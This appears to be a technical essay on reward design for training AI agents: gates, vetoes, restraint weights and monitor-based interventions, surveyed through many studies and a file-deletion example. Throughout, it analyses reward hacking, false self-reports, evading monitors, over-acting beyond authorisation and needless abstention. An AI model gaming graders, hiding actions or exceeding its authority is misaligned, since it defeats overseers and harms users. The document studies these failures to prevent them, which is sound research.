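| Property of the task | Suitable grader |
|---|---|
| A protected record shows the result, such as files before and after | Rule |
| The task states limits on paths, recipients or spending | Rule applied to logged actions |
| The answer is short and has one standard form | Rule |
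| The answer is short but has many correct forms | Rule, with a model to recheck rejections |
| The output is code, and hidden tests cover it well | Unit tests |
| The output is code, and the tests are thin or open to the agent | Unit tests, after repairs |
| A shortcut passes the rule more easily than honest work | A rule that tests the intended property, or a judge if no such rule exists |
| The agent reports on its own actions | Rule for listed facts, judge for the prose |
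| Success depends on what the request implied | Judge that sees the full request and its context |
| Quality depends on style, explanation or advice | Judge with a rubric |

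## Should a failed check cancel the reward, reduce it, or remove the sample?

A rubric can use a program for one criterion and a judge for another, but GRPO still needs a single reward for each run. Suppose a program finds that an agent deleted files it should have left alone. The training system could reduce the run's reward, cancel it, or leave the run out of the update. The choice affects which runs training reinforces and how much a policy gains by getting past the check.

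### Four ways to combine verdicts

Let s be the rubric's weighted sum. Without a gate, the reward is r = s. For a gate, let g be 1 if the run passes a particular check and 0 if it fails. A hard gate cancels the reward of a failed run:

$$r = g\,s$$

A soft gate multiplies the score of a failed run by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

$$r = \big(\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,g\big)\,s$$

A veto is a hard gate with several checks, any of which can cancel the reward. If V is the set of criteria with this power and c_k is 1 when the run meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, then

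$$r = s \prod_{k \in V} c_k$$

Here are the four runs from the file-deletion example, with "nothing else changed" as the restraint check and "file deleted" as the completion check:

| Run | Weighted sum | Hard gate on restraint | Soft gate on restraint (λ = 0.5) | Veto on restraint and completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Over-acting, honest report | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
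| Idle, honest report | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Over-acting, false report | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The hard gate on restraint keeps training from favoring over-action but can make it favor doing nothing. In a group of four honest over-acting runs and four idle ones, the weighted sum gave over-action an advantage of +1, whereas the gate gives over-action −1 and idleness +1. Most users would rather have an idle agent than one that deletes their files, but a policy that stops attempting tasks also stops producing the clean runs it needs to learn from.

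Multiplying the reward by λ after a failed check, instead of cancelling it, only changes which failure earns more. An honest over-acting run earns 0.8λ and an idle run earns 0.5, so the idle run earns more if λ is below 0.625 and the over-acting run earns more if λ is above it.

The veto gives both kinds of failure the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from a group without a clean run. If 1% of runs are clean, only about 8% of groups of eight contain one. If 10% are clean, 57% of groups do. When a group has one clean run and seven failures, the update pushes the policy strongly towards the clean run.

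The veto and the hard gate also remove a useful incentive to admit mistakes. Under the weighted sum, an agent that has deleted too much still earns 0.3 by admitting it. Under either one, the agent earns nothing whether it admits the mistake or lies about it.

### What a missed over-action is worth

Under the weighted sum, a run that makes extra deletions without hiding them earns 0.8, or 1.0 if the grader overlooks them. Hiding the deletions therefore raises the reward by 0.2. With a hard gate, hiding them raises the reward from 0 to 1.0.

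GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so these raw figures don't translate directly into training pressure. If a group contains only clean and honest over-acting runs, the gate makes no difference to the advantages. It does matter in mixed groups. Suppose four runs are idle, three over-act and get caught, and one over-acts without the grader noticing:

| Run | Weighted sum | Advantage | Hard gate on restraint | Advantage |
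|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-acting, missed | 1.0 | +1.75 | 1.0 | +1.89 |
| Over-acting, caught | 0.8 | +0.67 | 0 | −1.13 |
| Idle | 0.5 | −0.94 | 0.5 | +0.38 |

The gate works on the runs that the grader catches. But the advantage gap between a missed over-action and a caught one grows from 1.1 to 3.0, so training reinforces whatever hid the deletions almost three times as strongly.

The policy can't easily exploit a hard gate if a program decides it by comparing the folder before and after the run. If an LLM judge reads the agent's log instead, a misleading summary might let a failing run keep its full reward. A mistaken rejection also takes 1.0 from a clean run, instead of the 0.2 it would lose on a criterion worth two points out of ten. A judge that is good enough for that criterion may therefore not be good enough for a hard gate.

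### A hard gate on proofs

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, compared the three kinds of gate directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems that introduce a new mathematical concept and usually end by asking for a proof. An LLM judge, o3-mini, compared each proof with a reference solution written by a person. It decided whether the proof was correct (c = 1 or 0) and rated the reasoning p from 1 to 5. With the hard gate, the reward was

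$$r = c\,\big(0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\ p/4)\big)$$

A proof earns at least 0.7 if it is correct and nothing if it is wrong, however well it is written. The problem states the claim to be proved, so without this rule a model could copy the conclusion, add invalid steps and still earn points for reasoning.

| Gate | Test accuracy | Wrong proofs with a high reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.13% | 34.2% |
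| Soft | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| Hard | 45.65% | 0.0% |

Tu and colleagues treat the last column as the rate of reward hacking. The ranking makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. The test had only 46 problems, so the hard gate's lead is two problems over the soft gate and three over no gate. Three hard-gate training runs with different seeds also differed by up to two problems. The result also depended on the two constants in the formula (0.6 and 4). With eight other combinations, accuracy was between 39.4% and 42.8%, about the same as with the soft gate. The hard gate's 0.0% may partly reflect how the researchers counted reward hacking, because a hard gate gives wrong proofs no reward.

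The result is more plausible because training compared only two outputs per problem. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 30% chance of success, both fail about half the time. In a group of two, GRPO gives +1 to the output with the higher reward and −1 to the other, however close the rewards are. Without a hard gate, a large share of the updates could favour the more polished of two wrong proofs as strongly as other updates favour a right proof over a wrong one. With the hard gate, two wrong proofs get the same reward, so neither is favoured.

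The gate worked here even though an LLM judge applied it. But the judge had a complete reference proof, and its verdicts matched those of two of the paper's authors on 19 of 20 randomly chosen responses.

### A veto is only as good as its criteria

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM-operated veto for open-ended requests. During training, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring response with an answer written in advance by GPT-4.1. If the response exploits a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds one that forbids the exploit. Failing any added criterion cancels the reward. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy returned Python code. The judge then added a criterion requiring a broadcast script.

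The researchers also tried counting the added criteria in the ordinary average, which let the policy make up for failing one by meeting others. A Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with the veto scored higher than one trained with averaging, with 82.9 versus 80.8 on InfoBench, a test of instruction following, and 9.3 versus 5.1 on the version of Arena-Hard that controls for style.

Li and colleagues warn that a veto amplifies a badly specified constraint, and another of their experiments supports this. When they removed the GPT-4.1 answers that the judge had used for comparison when identifying exploits, human reviewers' agreement with its decisions fell from 99.1% to 67.1%. The policy trained with this less reliable veto scored 77.4 on InfoBench, compared with 81.2 under the original rubric with no added criteria, so for instruction following the veto did more harm than leaving the exploits alone.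 It still helped on the ordinary Arena-Hard test, where the policy scored 4.4 compared with 2.0.

### Thresholds on continuous scores

Whether a file was deleted has a yes-or-no answer. Length does not, so a hard gate on length needs a threshold. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tested an alternative called Group Relative Reward Rescaling. If R is the reward for the task, ℓ the length of the response and ℓ̄ the average length in its group, the new reward is

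$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

This soft gate reduces the reward more as responses get longer. At α = 0.33, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%.

The usual alternative is to add a bonus for short responses. When the researchers tried this, performance fell badly at every bonus strength they tested, because the policy could earn the bonus by being brief without doing the task well. Similarly, if a rubric adds points for restraint, the idle agent can earn them without doing the job. Multiplying task completion by restraint would remove this shortcut, because an agent that completed nothing would earn nothing.

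The researchers also tried applying the length penalty only to responses that scored above a quality threshold. For a task with right and wrong answers, this works the same way as multiplying. For chat, where a reward model gave continuous scores, every threshold led to a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO, and responses became shorter than those of the untrained model. Li and colleagues attribute this to the jump at the threshold. If a penalty of 0.1 starts at a quality of 0.5, a response rated 0.51 earns 0.41 while a response rated 0.49 still earns 0.49, so training favours the worse response.

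This doesn't conflict with the result for proofs. In *H2R*, passing the gate lets the policy earn the reward, whereas crossing the threshold in the length experiment triggers a penalty. The length experiment is a good reason to avoid arbitrary cut-offs on continuous scores, but it does not show that a wrong proof should earn partial credit.

With the sliding scale, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, and its responses averaged 1,178 tokens. With ordinary GRPO, it scored 90.6 and averaged 2,343 tokens. The researchers used a short calibration run to find the largest α at which a top-scoring response of average length almost always kept an advantage of zero or more. Teams could use the same test for other soft gates, because a gate that gives typical good outputs a negative advantage is too strong.

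Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also uses a smooth gate, built from the SiLU function. The book describes training runs on one or a few GPUs, including runs that trained a search agent. Verma recommends making the reward depend on correctness when the reward rises but test scores fall. If the reward is stuck at zero, Verma recommends giving partial credit first, then gating on correctness once the policy starts exploiting the combined reward. This advice comes from one person's projects, but it addresses the main weakness of a hard gate, which is that the policy learns nothing while every attempt fails.

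### A rule as the gate, with a learned score inside

Another way to keep a signal when every attempt fails is to rank the failures without letting any of them outrank a success. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, do this for mathematics with a method called HERO. A rule accepts or rejects each answer, and a reward model scores its quality. HERO then rescales the scores separately among the accepted and the rejected answers in a group. If u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, the reward is

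$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the rule rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the rule accepts it} \end{cases}$$

With α and β at 0.05, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems that the rule could check. The table shows its average score on four tests with easy-to-check answers and its score on HardVerify-Math, which has many answers in awkward formats. GPT-4o graded the HardVerify-Math answers.

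| Reward | Four easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| (Before reinforcement learning) | 48.2 | 50.8 |
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Rule alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Best weighted sum of the two | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

A weighted sum of the two signals was hardly better than the rule alone, so most of HERO's benefit came from how it combined them. In a separate comparison, ranking only the rejected answers raised the HardVerify-Math score from 62.2 to 68.4, while ranking only the accepted ones raised it to 65.2.

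This seems to contradict *H2R*, where giving credit to wrong proofs did harm. The difference may come from how often a whole group fails. In a group with four accepted and four rejected answers, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the reward model can separate the best and worst rejected answers by only about 0.2 in advantage. If the rule rejects the whole group, GRPO scales the same small reward differences up to full-size advantages, and the reward model alone determines the update. HERO compared eight answers at a time on problems the rule could check, and on one test the rule eventually accepted about three quarters of the policy's training answers. Groups with no accepted answer were therefore probably much less common than in *H2R*, which compared only two proofs at a time, on difficult claims.

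Relying on the reward model alone is risky. When Tao and colleagues used it as the only reward for problems the rule couldn't check, the reward kept rising while accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150.

A hard gate that rarely accepts an answer can waste most of a training run, even if its acceptances are reliable. On 2,000 problems whose answers were hard to check, training with the rule alone left the average on the four easily checked tests at 47.4, slightly below the 48.2 before reinforcement learning. HERO reached 56.8.

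### How strong should a soft gate be?

A gate can also use a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a small network, the auditor, to estimate the probability A that a response is genuine and not an exploit. The auditor reads the reward model's internal activations, and a second policy keeps searching for exploits that it misses. The researchers then freeze the auditor and train the main policy on

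$$r = R\,A^{\gamma}$$

where R is the reward model's score and γ sets the strength of the gate. On a test set where both kinds of response had high rewards, A averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. The table shows what share of its reward a response keeps at these values, and at an A of 0.6, which a genuine answer might get if it looks a little suspicious.

| γ | Genuine (A = 0.89) | Uncertain (A = 0.6) | Exploit (A = 0.21) |
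|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 60% | 21% |
| 2 | 79% | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 70% | 22% | 1% |

Raising γ from 1 to 2 nearly eliminates the reward for a typical exploit. Raising it to 3 reduces that reward only slightly further but greatly reduces the reward for the uncertain answer. The best value in the experiments was 2 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and for overlong responses, and 3 for code that games its tests. Stronger gates reduced exploitation further but began to suppress genuine answers.

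At its best strength, the soft gate cut the share of Llama-3.1-8B's code that gamed the tests from 56.9% to 18.4%. The share of problems the model solved on held-out tests rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.4%. The auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of responses, depending on the task and the type of error. A soft gate suits a checker with this error rate because a hard gate would cancel the whole reward for every genuine response the auditor misclassified.

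The formula's multiplier works only when rewards are never negative, because multiplying a score of −2 by 0.1 raises it to −0.2. Beigi and colleagues used PPO, which does not have to divide rewards by a group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, so a soft gate that halves every reward in a group has no effect on the update.

### Who operates the gate, and how often it opens

The results are fairly consistent once we account for these two things. A hard gate did best when its operator was reliable, as with reference proofs in *H2R* and GPT-4.1's answers in *CARE*. Without those answers, *CARE*'s veto sometimes did worse than no veto. For an operator with a noticeable error rate, such as the auditor, a soft gate limits the harm from each mistake.

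Whether a model can learn from a reliable hard gate depends on how often its samples pass. If a typical group contains both passes and failures, cancelling the reward for failures loses little. If most groups contain only failures, partial credit keeps training going, but the grader that scores those failures then determines the updates. That may be acceptable for a few hundred steps with a good grader, but it is risky for a long run.

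For the file-deletion agent, the main problem is getting clean runs rather than the gate's reliability, because a program can operate the gate. Copying HERO's narrow band does not avoid this problem. Suppose each failed run kept a tenth of its weighted sum, so the honest over-acting run got 0.08 and the idle one got 0.05. In a group with no clean runs, GRPO would scale up that 0.03 gap and push the policy towards over-action just as hard as before. A developer who uses a band has to decide which failure is worse and give it the lower reward.

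It is probably better to start by making clean runs more common, either with easier tasks or with examples of good behaviour for the policy to imitate. Once most groups contain a clean run, cancelling the reward for any run that fails on either restraint or completion ranks the runs correctly, and neither over-action nor idleness is rewarded.

### Penalising a flagged run or dropping it

A training system can also leave flagged runs out of the update. Suppose a group has two clean runs, three idle runs and three over-acting runs, and the check flags only the over-acting ones. The first column shows the advantages when flagged runs get a reward of zero. The second shows the advantages when the system removes the flagged runs and computes the mean and standard deviation from the remaining five.

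| Run | Advantage if flagged runs earn 0 | Advantage if flagged runs are dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | +1.44 | +1.22 |
| Idle | +0.16 | −0.82 |
| Over-acting | −1.12 | none |

Penalizing over-acting runs lowers the group's average reward, so idle runs score slightly above average and training reinforces them. If the system drops the over-acting runs instead, idle runs are compared only with clean runs, and training discourages them. If all the remaining runs are idle, dropping produces no training signal, while a penalty still trains the policy to do nothing.

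The drawback of dropping a run is that it never directly discourages over-action. The behaviour becomes rarer only as training makes other behaviour more likely. If the policy over-acts in nearly every run, few runs are left to learn from.

Dropping a run also does less harm when the check flags it wrongly, because it only loses a good example. A penalty on an authorised deletion trains the policy against such deletions, and in the experiments by Yue and Vance, a few unfair verdicts of this kind were enough to make a model avoid a whole category of question. But if the check wrongly flags every authorised deletion and those runs are dropped, the policy is never rewarded for one and may not learn to carry them out.

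Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied how to act on such flags. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems, with ten seeds per setting, and left a loophole that let it replace the function that runs the tests. A monitor looked for this cheating. Interventions that gave the policy a stronger signal from the monitor suppressed the cheating more, but also made the policy more likely to learn to evade the monitor. A penalty gives a stronger signal than dropping the sample because it moves the policy away from runs the monitor catches as well as towards those it misses.

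Dropping flagged samples does not remove the incentive to evade the monitor. A cheating run that the monitor misses stays in the group with a high reward, and training reinforces it under either method.

Whether a penalty works also depends on how much reward honest attempts earn. In one test, the researchers simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random. They estimated that cheating then earned 0.8 on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt, when the policy could solve about 35% of the problems. On problems the policy cannot solve, cheating earns more, because honest code that compiles but fails the tests earns only 0.5. This may partly explain why adding easier problems to the training set reduced cheating, with and without a monitor.

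### Confining the update to removable parameters

GRAFT (October 2026) is a third option for flagged samples. It lets them train the model, but confines their updates to a set of parameters that developers can remove after training. The flagged behaviour can then develop in a part of the model that users never receive. A penalty would instead push the whole model away from the behaviour, and dropping the samples would lose whatever they could teach.

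For the file-deletion agent, the clean runs would update the main parameters and the over-acting runs would update only the removable ones. A flagged run would not directly train the main parameters towards over-action, even if it earned a high reward. Wrongly flagging a clean run would do limited harm, because the model would lose what it learned from that run but would not learn to avoid the run's actions.

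The approach still depends on the check flagging over-acting runs. A run it misses updates the main parameters like any other, and removing the extra parameters afterwards does not undo that. Removal could also take away useful skills, because a run that deletes too many files also includes finding and deleting the right one. A fair test would compare the model after removal with one trained without the flagged runs, measuring how often each model over-acts and how many authorised tasks it completes.

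## How much weight should restraint criteria carry?

Most rubrics treat restraint as one weighted criterion among many, whereas a gate lets one check decide the whole reward. In the file-deletion rubric, "nothing else changed" is worth two points out of ten, which is too few to rank an agent that does too much below one that does nothing. A heavier weight corrects that ranking, but it doesn't by itself teach an agent which actions the user authorised, and it raises the reward for fooling the judge.

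### Why restraint comes cheap

Rubric writers mostly list what a good output should contain. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, these criteria carried about ten times as much weight as criteria about what to avoid. This is partly because writers can find what the agent should do in the task description, but they can't list every way it might do too much.

The instructions for writing rubrics can add to the imbalance. Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric-writing model four categories of criteria. Three are for facts, reasoning and detail that a response should include, and the fourth, Pitfall, covers omissions as well as mistakes. They suggested making conciseness an Optional criterion if brevity matters, but Optional criteria have the lowest of the four weights.

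Some rubrics subtract points for unwanted behaviour. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula, which divides the total by the sum of the positive weights and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Once penalties have brought a score down to zero, further faults don't lower it.

Agent benchmarks are skewed in a similar way, which *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls compliance bias. An agent that guesses a missing record number gets full credit if the guess is right, while one that stops to ask uses up turns and may get no credit. The paper also cites a finding that graders for web agents give an agent that holds back the same score of zero as one that leaks the user's card details.

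### The weight at which the ranking flips

If the restraint criterion in the file-deletion rubric is worth w points, and deleting the file is still worth 5 and an accurate report 3, the maximum score is 8 + w.

| Run | Points | Score, w = 2 | Score, w = 5 | Score, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 + w | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Over-acting, honest report | 8 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Idle, honest report | 3 + w | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
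| Over-acting, false report | 5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The clean run, which does the job without over-acting, always scores highest. An honest run that over-acts scores 8, and an idle run scores 3 + w, where w is the weight on restraint, so over-acting beats doing nothing when w is below 5. The break-even weight equals the points for doing the job because the over-acting run loses the restraint points and the idle run loses the job points.

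If a group contains only honest over-acting runs and idle runs, the GRPO update depends on which kind scores higher, not on the size of the gap. Raising the restraint weight w from 2 to 4 therefore leaves the update unchanged, but raising it from 4.9 to 5.1 reverses it.

The size of the weight starts to matter once some runs are clean. With w below 5, training discourages over-action only if

$$\frac{\text{clean runs}}{\text{idle runs}} > \frac{5-w}{w}$$

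This ratio is 1.5 at w = 2 and 0.25 at w = 4. When w is above 5, the danger is idleness, which training discourages only if the ratio of clean to over-acting runs exceeds (w − 5)/5. At w = 10, for example, clean runs must outnumber over-acting ones. At w = 5, a single clean run in the group discourages both failures. Equal weights for restraint and completion are therefore a sensible default, unless the developer has a reason to prefer one failure to the other.

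### When an uncertain action pays

An agent often has to act without being sure that an action is right. Suppose that a right action earns b, a wrong one costs c, and holding back earns nothing. If the action has a probability p of being right, it pays on average when

$$pb - (1-p)c > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If the penalty for a wrong action equals the gain from a right one, the agent should act when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A developer who wants it to act only above 90% has to make the penalty nine times the gain.

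*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes a training environment in which an agent investigates a simulated cyberattack by reading logs, alerts and emails, and can contain it by isolating a machine, blocking a domain or resetting an account. A correct containment step earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5, so containment raises the expected score when the probability that it is correct exceeds 0.5/1.5, or one third. Every step also subtracts 0.1 points, which raises the threshold to 40%.

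Barnes says the reward penalises wrong containment more than inaction, because isolating the wrong server can take down a working service. But an agent that leaves a real target alone gives up a whole point, which is twice the penalty for a wrong containment.

The penalties are also capped within each category. After an agent reaches the cap, another wrong action reduces its reward by only the 0.1 deducted for the step, and the threshold falls to 10%. Investigating further then makes little sense, because a log query loses the same 0.1 as the mistake it might prevent.

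Barnes tested four models on 40 incidents each, and separately trained a small one, Qwen3-4B, on the reward.

| Model | Contained something (% of incidents) | Made a wrong containment (% of incidents) | Real targets contained (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 3.46 |
| Gemini 3 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85 | 72 | 85 | 2.76 |
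| Qwen3-4B, after training | 75 | 70 | 47.5 | not reported |

Barnes concludes that three of the models contained nearly everything they could. That may be too strong, since the four models averaged only 1.15 to 1.40 wrong containments per incident. These mistakes lowered the reward by about 0.6 to 0.7 points, which is small compared with rewards of around 3. The model that over-contained in the fewest incidents received the lowest reward, partly because it also missed more real targets. None of the four was trained on this reward, so it did not cause what they did, but training on it would tend to favour the behaviour of the three highest-scoring models.

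The training result is preliminary. Barnes writes that the small model, Qwen3-4B, learned to act "less frequently but not more accurately". It made at least one wrong containment in 93% of the incidents where it contained anything, compared with 85% for Sonnet 4.5. But Barnes gives no figures for Qwen3-4B before training, so it is hard to say what the reward taught it. The study also did not vary the penalty.

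### Acting less is different from telling cases apart

An agent can reduce its over-actions by recognising when to hold back or by doing less of everything. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of a pair, the user asks the agent to save the boarding pass for a particular booking. In the other, the user leaves out the booking number and the inbox holds several plausible emails, so the agent should ask which booking the user means. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs where the agent handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

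Two measures from signal detection theory describe the difference. D-prime measures how much more readily an agent abstains when it should than when it should not, so it is zero for an agent that cannot tell the cases apart. The decision criterion (unrelated to a rubric's criteria) measures the agent's overall leaning. It is positive if the agent needs a lot of evidence before it abstains and negative if it abstains readily. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar d-primes, 1.78 and 1.73, but their decision criteria were 0.47 and 0.01, so GPT-5.5 leaned much further towards acting.

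Liu and colleagues then added restraint instructions to the system prompt. The mild version allowed the agent to ask or decline if something was unclear. The strong version required it to check the request first and to refuse or ask if a check failed.

| Model and prompt | Paired accuracy (%) | False abstentions (%) | d-prime | Decision criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, original | 40.1 | 5.4 | 1.49 | 0.85 |
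| Gemini 3 Flash, strong | 62.9 | 11.5 | 1.90 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, original | 36.9 | 7.6 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, mild | 47.8 | 14.5 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, original | 59.1 | 18.8 | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strong | 51.2 | 40.7 | 1.77 | −0.65 |

The strong prompt helped Gemini 3 Flash a great deal. The model got better at telling the cases apart, but it also abstained more overall, and its false abstentions doubled. The mild prompt's effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro was almost entirely to make it act less often. Its d-prime hardly changed, but its paired accuracy rose by 11 points because it had been acting too often. A similar shift towards abstaining hurt Opus 4.7, which had started with little bias either way.

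This result comes from prompting, not training, and the researchers wrote the strong prompt with full knowledge of the benchmark's categories. A heavier restraint weight would plausibly have a similar effect, changing how readily an agent holds back more than how well it can tell when it should. Many current agents would benefit from that change. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures involved an agent going ahead after a tool had already returned the warning.

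### What happened when penalties got heavier

No published study seems to have varied only the weight of a restraint criterion that an LLM judges. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but its penalties come from the environment rather than an LLM judge. Its SafeTask benchmark has 1,295 harmless requests. In about 12% of episodes, a hidden hazard means that doing the task the direct way causes irreversible damage. The agent can check first, at a small cost. The table shows how many of the hazardous episodes ended in harm.

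| Training | Qwen3-8B (%) | OLMo-3-7B (%) | Gemma-3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 91.6 | 84.8 | 78.9 |
| GRPO | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| GRPO, penalties × 4 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| GRPO, penalties × 8 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.9 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 81.6 | 56.9 |

Even with penalties eight times as large, GRPO left every model more harmful than before training. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels most of the increase in the penalty. Suppose five of eight runs act directly and earn 1.0, two check first and earn 0.9, and one causes harm and gets −1. The harmful run's advantage is −2.64. Increasing the penalty to −8 only changes the advantage to −2.65, because the harmful run already ranked last.

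Groups in which no run causes harm also discourage caution. If six runs act directly and score 1.0 while two check first and score 0.9, the careful runs get an advantage of −1.73 for scoring 0.1 lower. A penalty for harm of any size doesn't change this, because no run in the group incurs it.

TAP keeps GRPO's standardised advantage z but turns it into a new one that concentrates on the worst runs:

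$$A_i = 1 - \frac{G\,e^{-2z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2z_j}}$$

In the group of eight with one harmful run, that run's advantage becomes −6.9, and the other seven each get about +1. The trained models still completed 94% to 99% of the hazard-free episodes. These results are the best evidence that training can give rare harm more weight. However, OLMo improved by only three points, and more than half of each model's hazardous episodes still ended in harm.

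Heavier penalties can work when they change which mistake the policy tends to make. *Don't Click That* (2026) trains web agents to resist deceptive interfaces, using a reward that weights errors by severity. Removing that weighting raised the rate of fatal errors from 9.75% to 27.53%. An agent can either miss a deception or raise a false alarm, so the relative penalties for these mistakes affect which one it risks.

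Fine adjustments to the weights seem to matter less than removing a whole score. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on a rubric with separate scores for tool use, tool arguments, the final response and helpfulness. Between fixed weights and weights that a model chose for each task, safety differed by at most 3.0 points and the ability to use tools by at most 1.0. Removing the tool-use score lowered safety by 5.7 points. Removing the arguments score raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered the ability to use tools by 3.8.

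Tu and Tu gave success a weight of 0.60 and excess authority only 0.20, with extra penalties for blocked actions and forbidden reads. By the file-deletion arithmetic, a run that succeeds by over-acting still scores well above one that fails. This probably did little harm because the untrained model already completed 64% of episodes safely, so most groups had clean runs to reinforce. Their method also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of a penalty still matters. They chose the weights by hand and did not test substantially different ones.

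### An inaccurate judge needs a heavier weight

The break-even weight of 5 assumes that every verdict is correct. If the judge makes random errors, it separates over-acting runs from restrained ones by only Jw points on average, where J is one minus its two error rates. Over-action then beats idleness unless

$$w > \frac{5}{J}$$

A judge with J = 0.7 needs a weight of 7.1, and no weight works if J is zero or negative. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's permission checker had a J of about 0.09 on the original requests, which would require a weight of about 56. When the scope was stated, J rose to 0.90 and the required weight would fall to about 5.6. Stating the scope therefore helps far more than any realistic change to the weight.

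A heavier weight also increases the reward the policy can gain from the judge's mistakes. In the earlier group of four idle runs, three over-acting runs that the judge catches and one that it misses, raising w from 2 to 5 widens the advantage gap between the missed run and the caught ones as much as a hard gate does. TAP's formula would further increase the effect of the judge's mistakes, because a clean run that the judge wrongly flagged could receive most of the group's negative advantage.

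This is the main argument against reweighting, and it applies mostly to LLM judges. *RLVP* used coded rules for its penalties and warns that with a learned judge of compliance, the model would just game the judge instead. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, training with the coded rules resulted in 0.66 harmful actions per episode, compared with 3.71 when training on the outcome alone. A program that compares the folder before and after could also be given a heavy weight fairly safely.

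Weights that adjust during training can still amplify the judge's mistakes. *Focal Reward* (2026) found that fixed weights produced only mild gains on the criteria with the most room for improvement. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead adds weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy keeps failing, and gives contraindications the heaviest base weight. If an agent started to over-act, this would automatically increase the penalty. But a criterion that the judge wrongly marks as failed would also gain weight. MetaRubric measures failures in a separate grading pass, which helps only if that pass doesn't repeat the mistake.

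Another option is to give less weight to criteria on which the judge is inconsistent. *RAR^2* (2026) separates stable differences between responses from noise in the verdicts on a single response. This would detect a judge whose verdicts vary on whether a deletion was authorised, but not one that is consistently wrong.

### Paired tasks

Changing the tasks is a better way to teach the agent to tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Pairs of tasks that differ only in what the user authorises would suit ordinary training as well as the experiment proposed earlier. In the file-deletion task, for example, the user could ask the agent to empty the folder in one version and to delete one outdated file in the other. The reward would favour deleting everything in the first version and deleting only the outdated file in the second. Any general push towards or away from deletion largely cancels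 out across the pair, which leaves the link between the action and the request.

The break-even rule helps decide what share of the tasks should authorise the action. A policy that always acts, whatever the request, is right only as often as the tasks authorise the action. If half of them do, and a right action adds as much reward as a wrong one subtracts, always acting and never acting both average zero reward. The policy can then do better only by telling authorised versions of a task from unauthorised ones. If only a tenth of the tasks authorise the action, never acting gets more reward than always acting, which amounts to a hidden increase in the restraint weight.

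There is some evidence that new training tasks can reduce unnecessary use of powerful tools without a change to the reward. After their main training, Tu and Tu tested the policy on ToolPrivBench, where a model can choose between ordinary and more powerful tools. It chose a more powerful tool than it needed in 45.0% of scenarios, about the same as the untrained model's 45.2%. They then trained it on 400 more tasks with the same reward formula. Half of these tasks were new and covered retries, tempting shortcuts and cases where a powerful tool was necessary. The rate fell to 38.1%. The new tasks were similar in style to the benchmark's, so this is weak evidence that the improvement generalizes.

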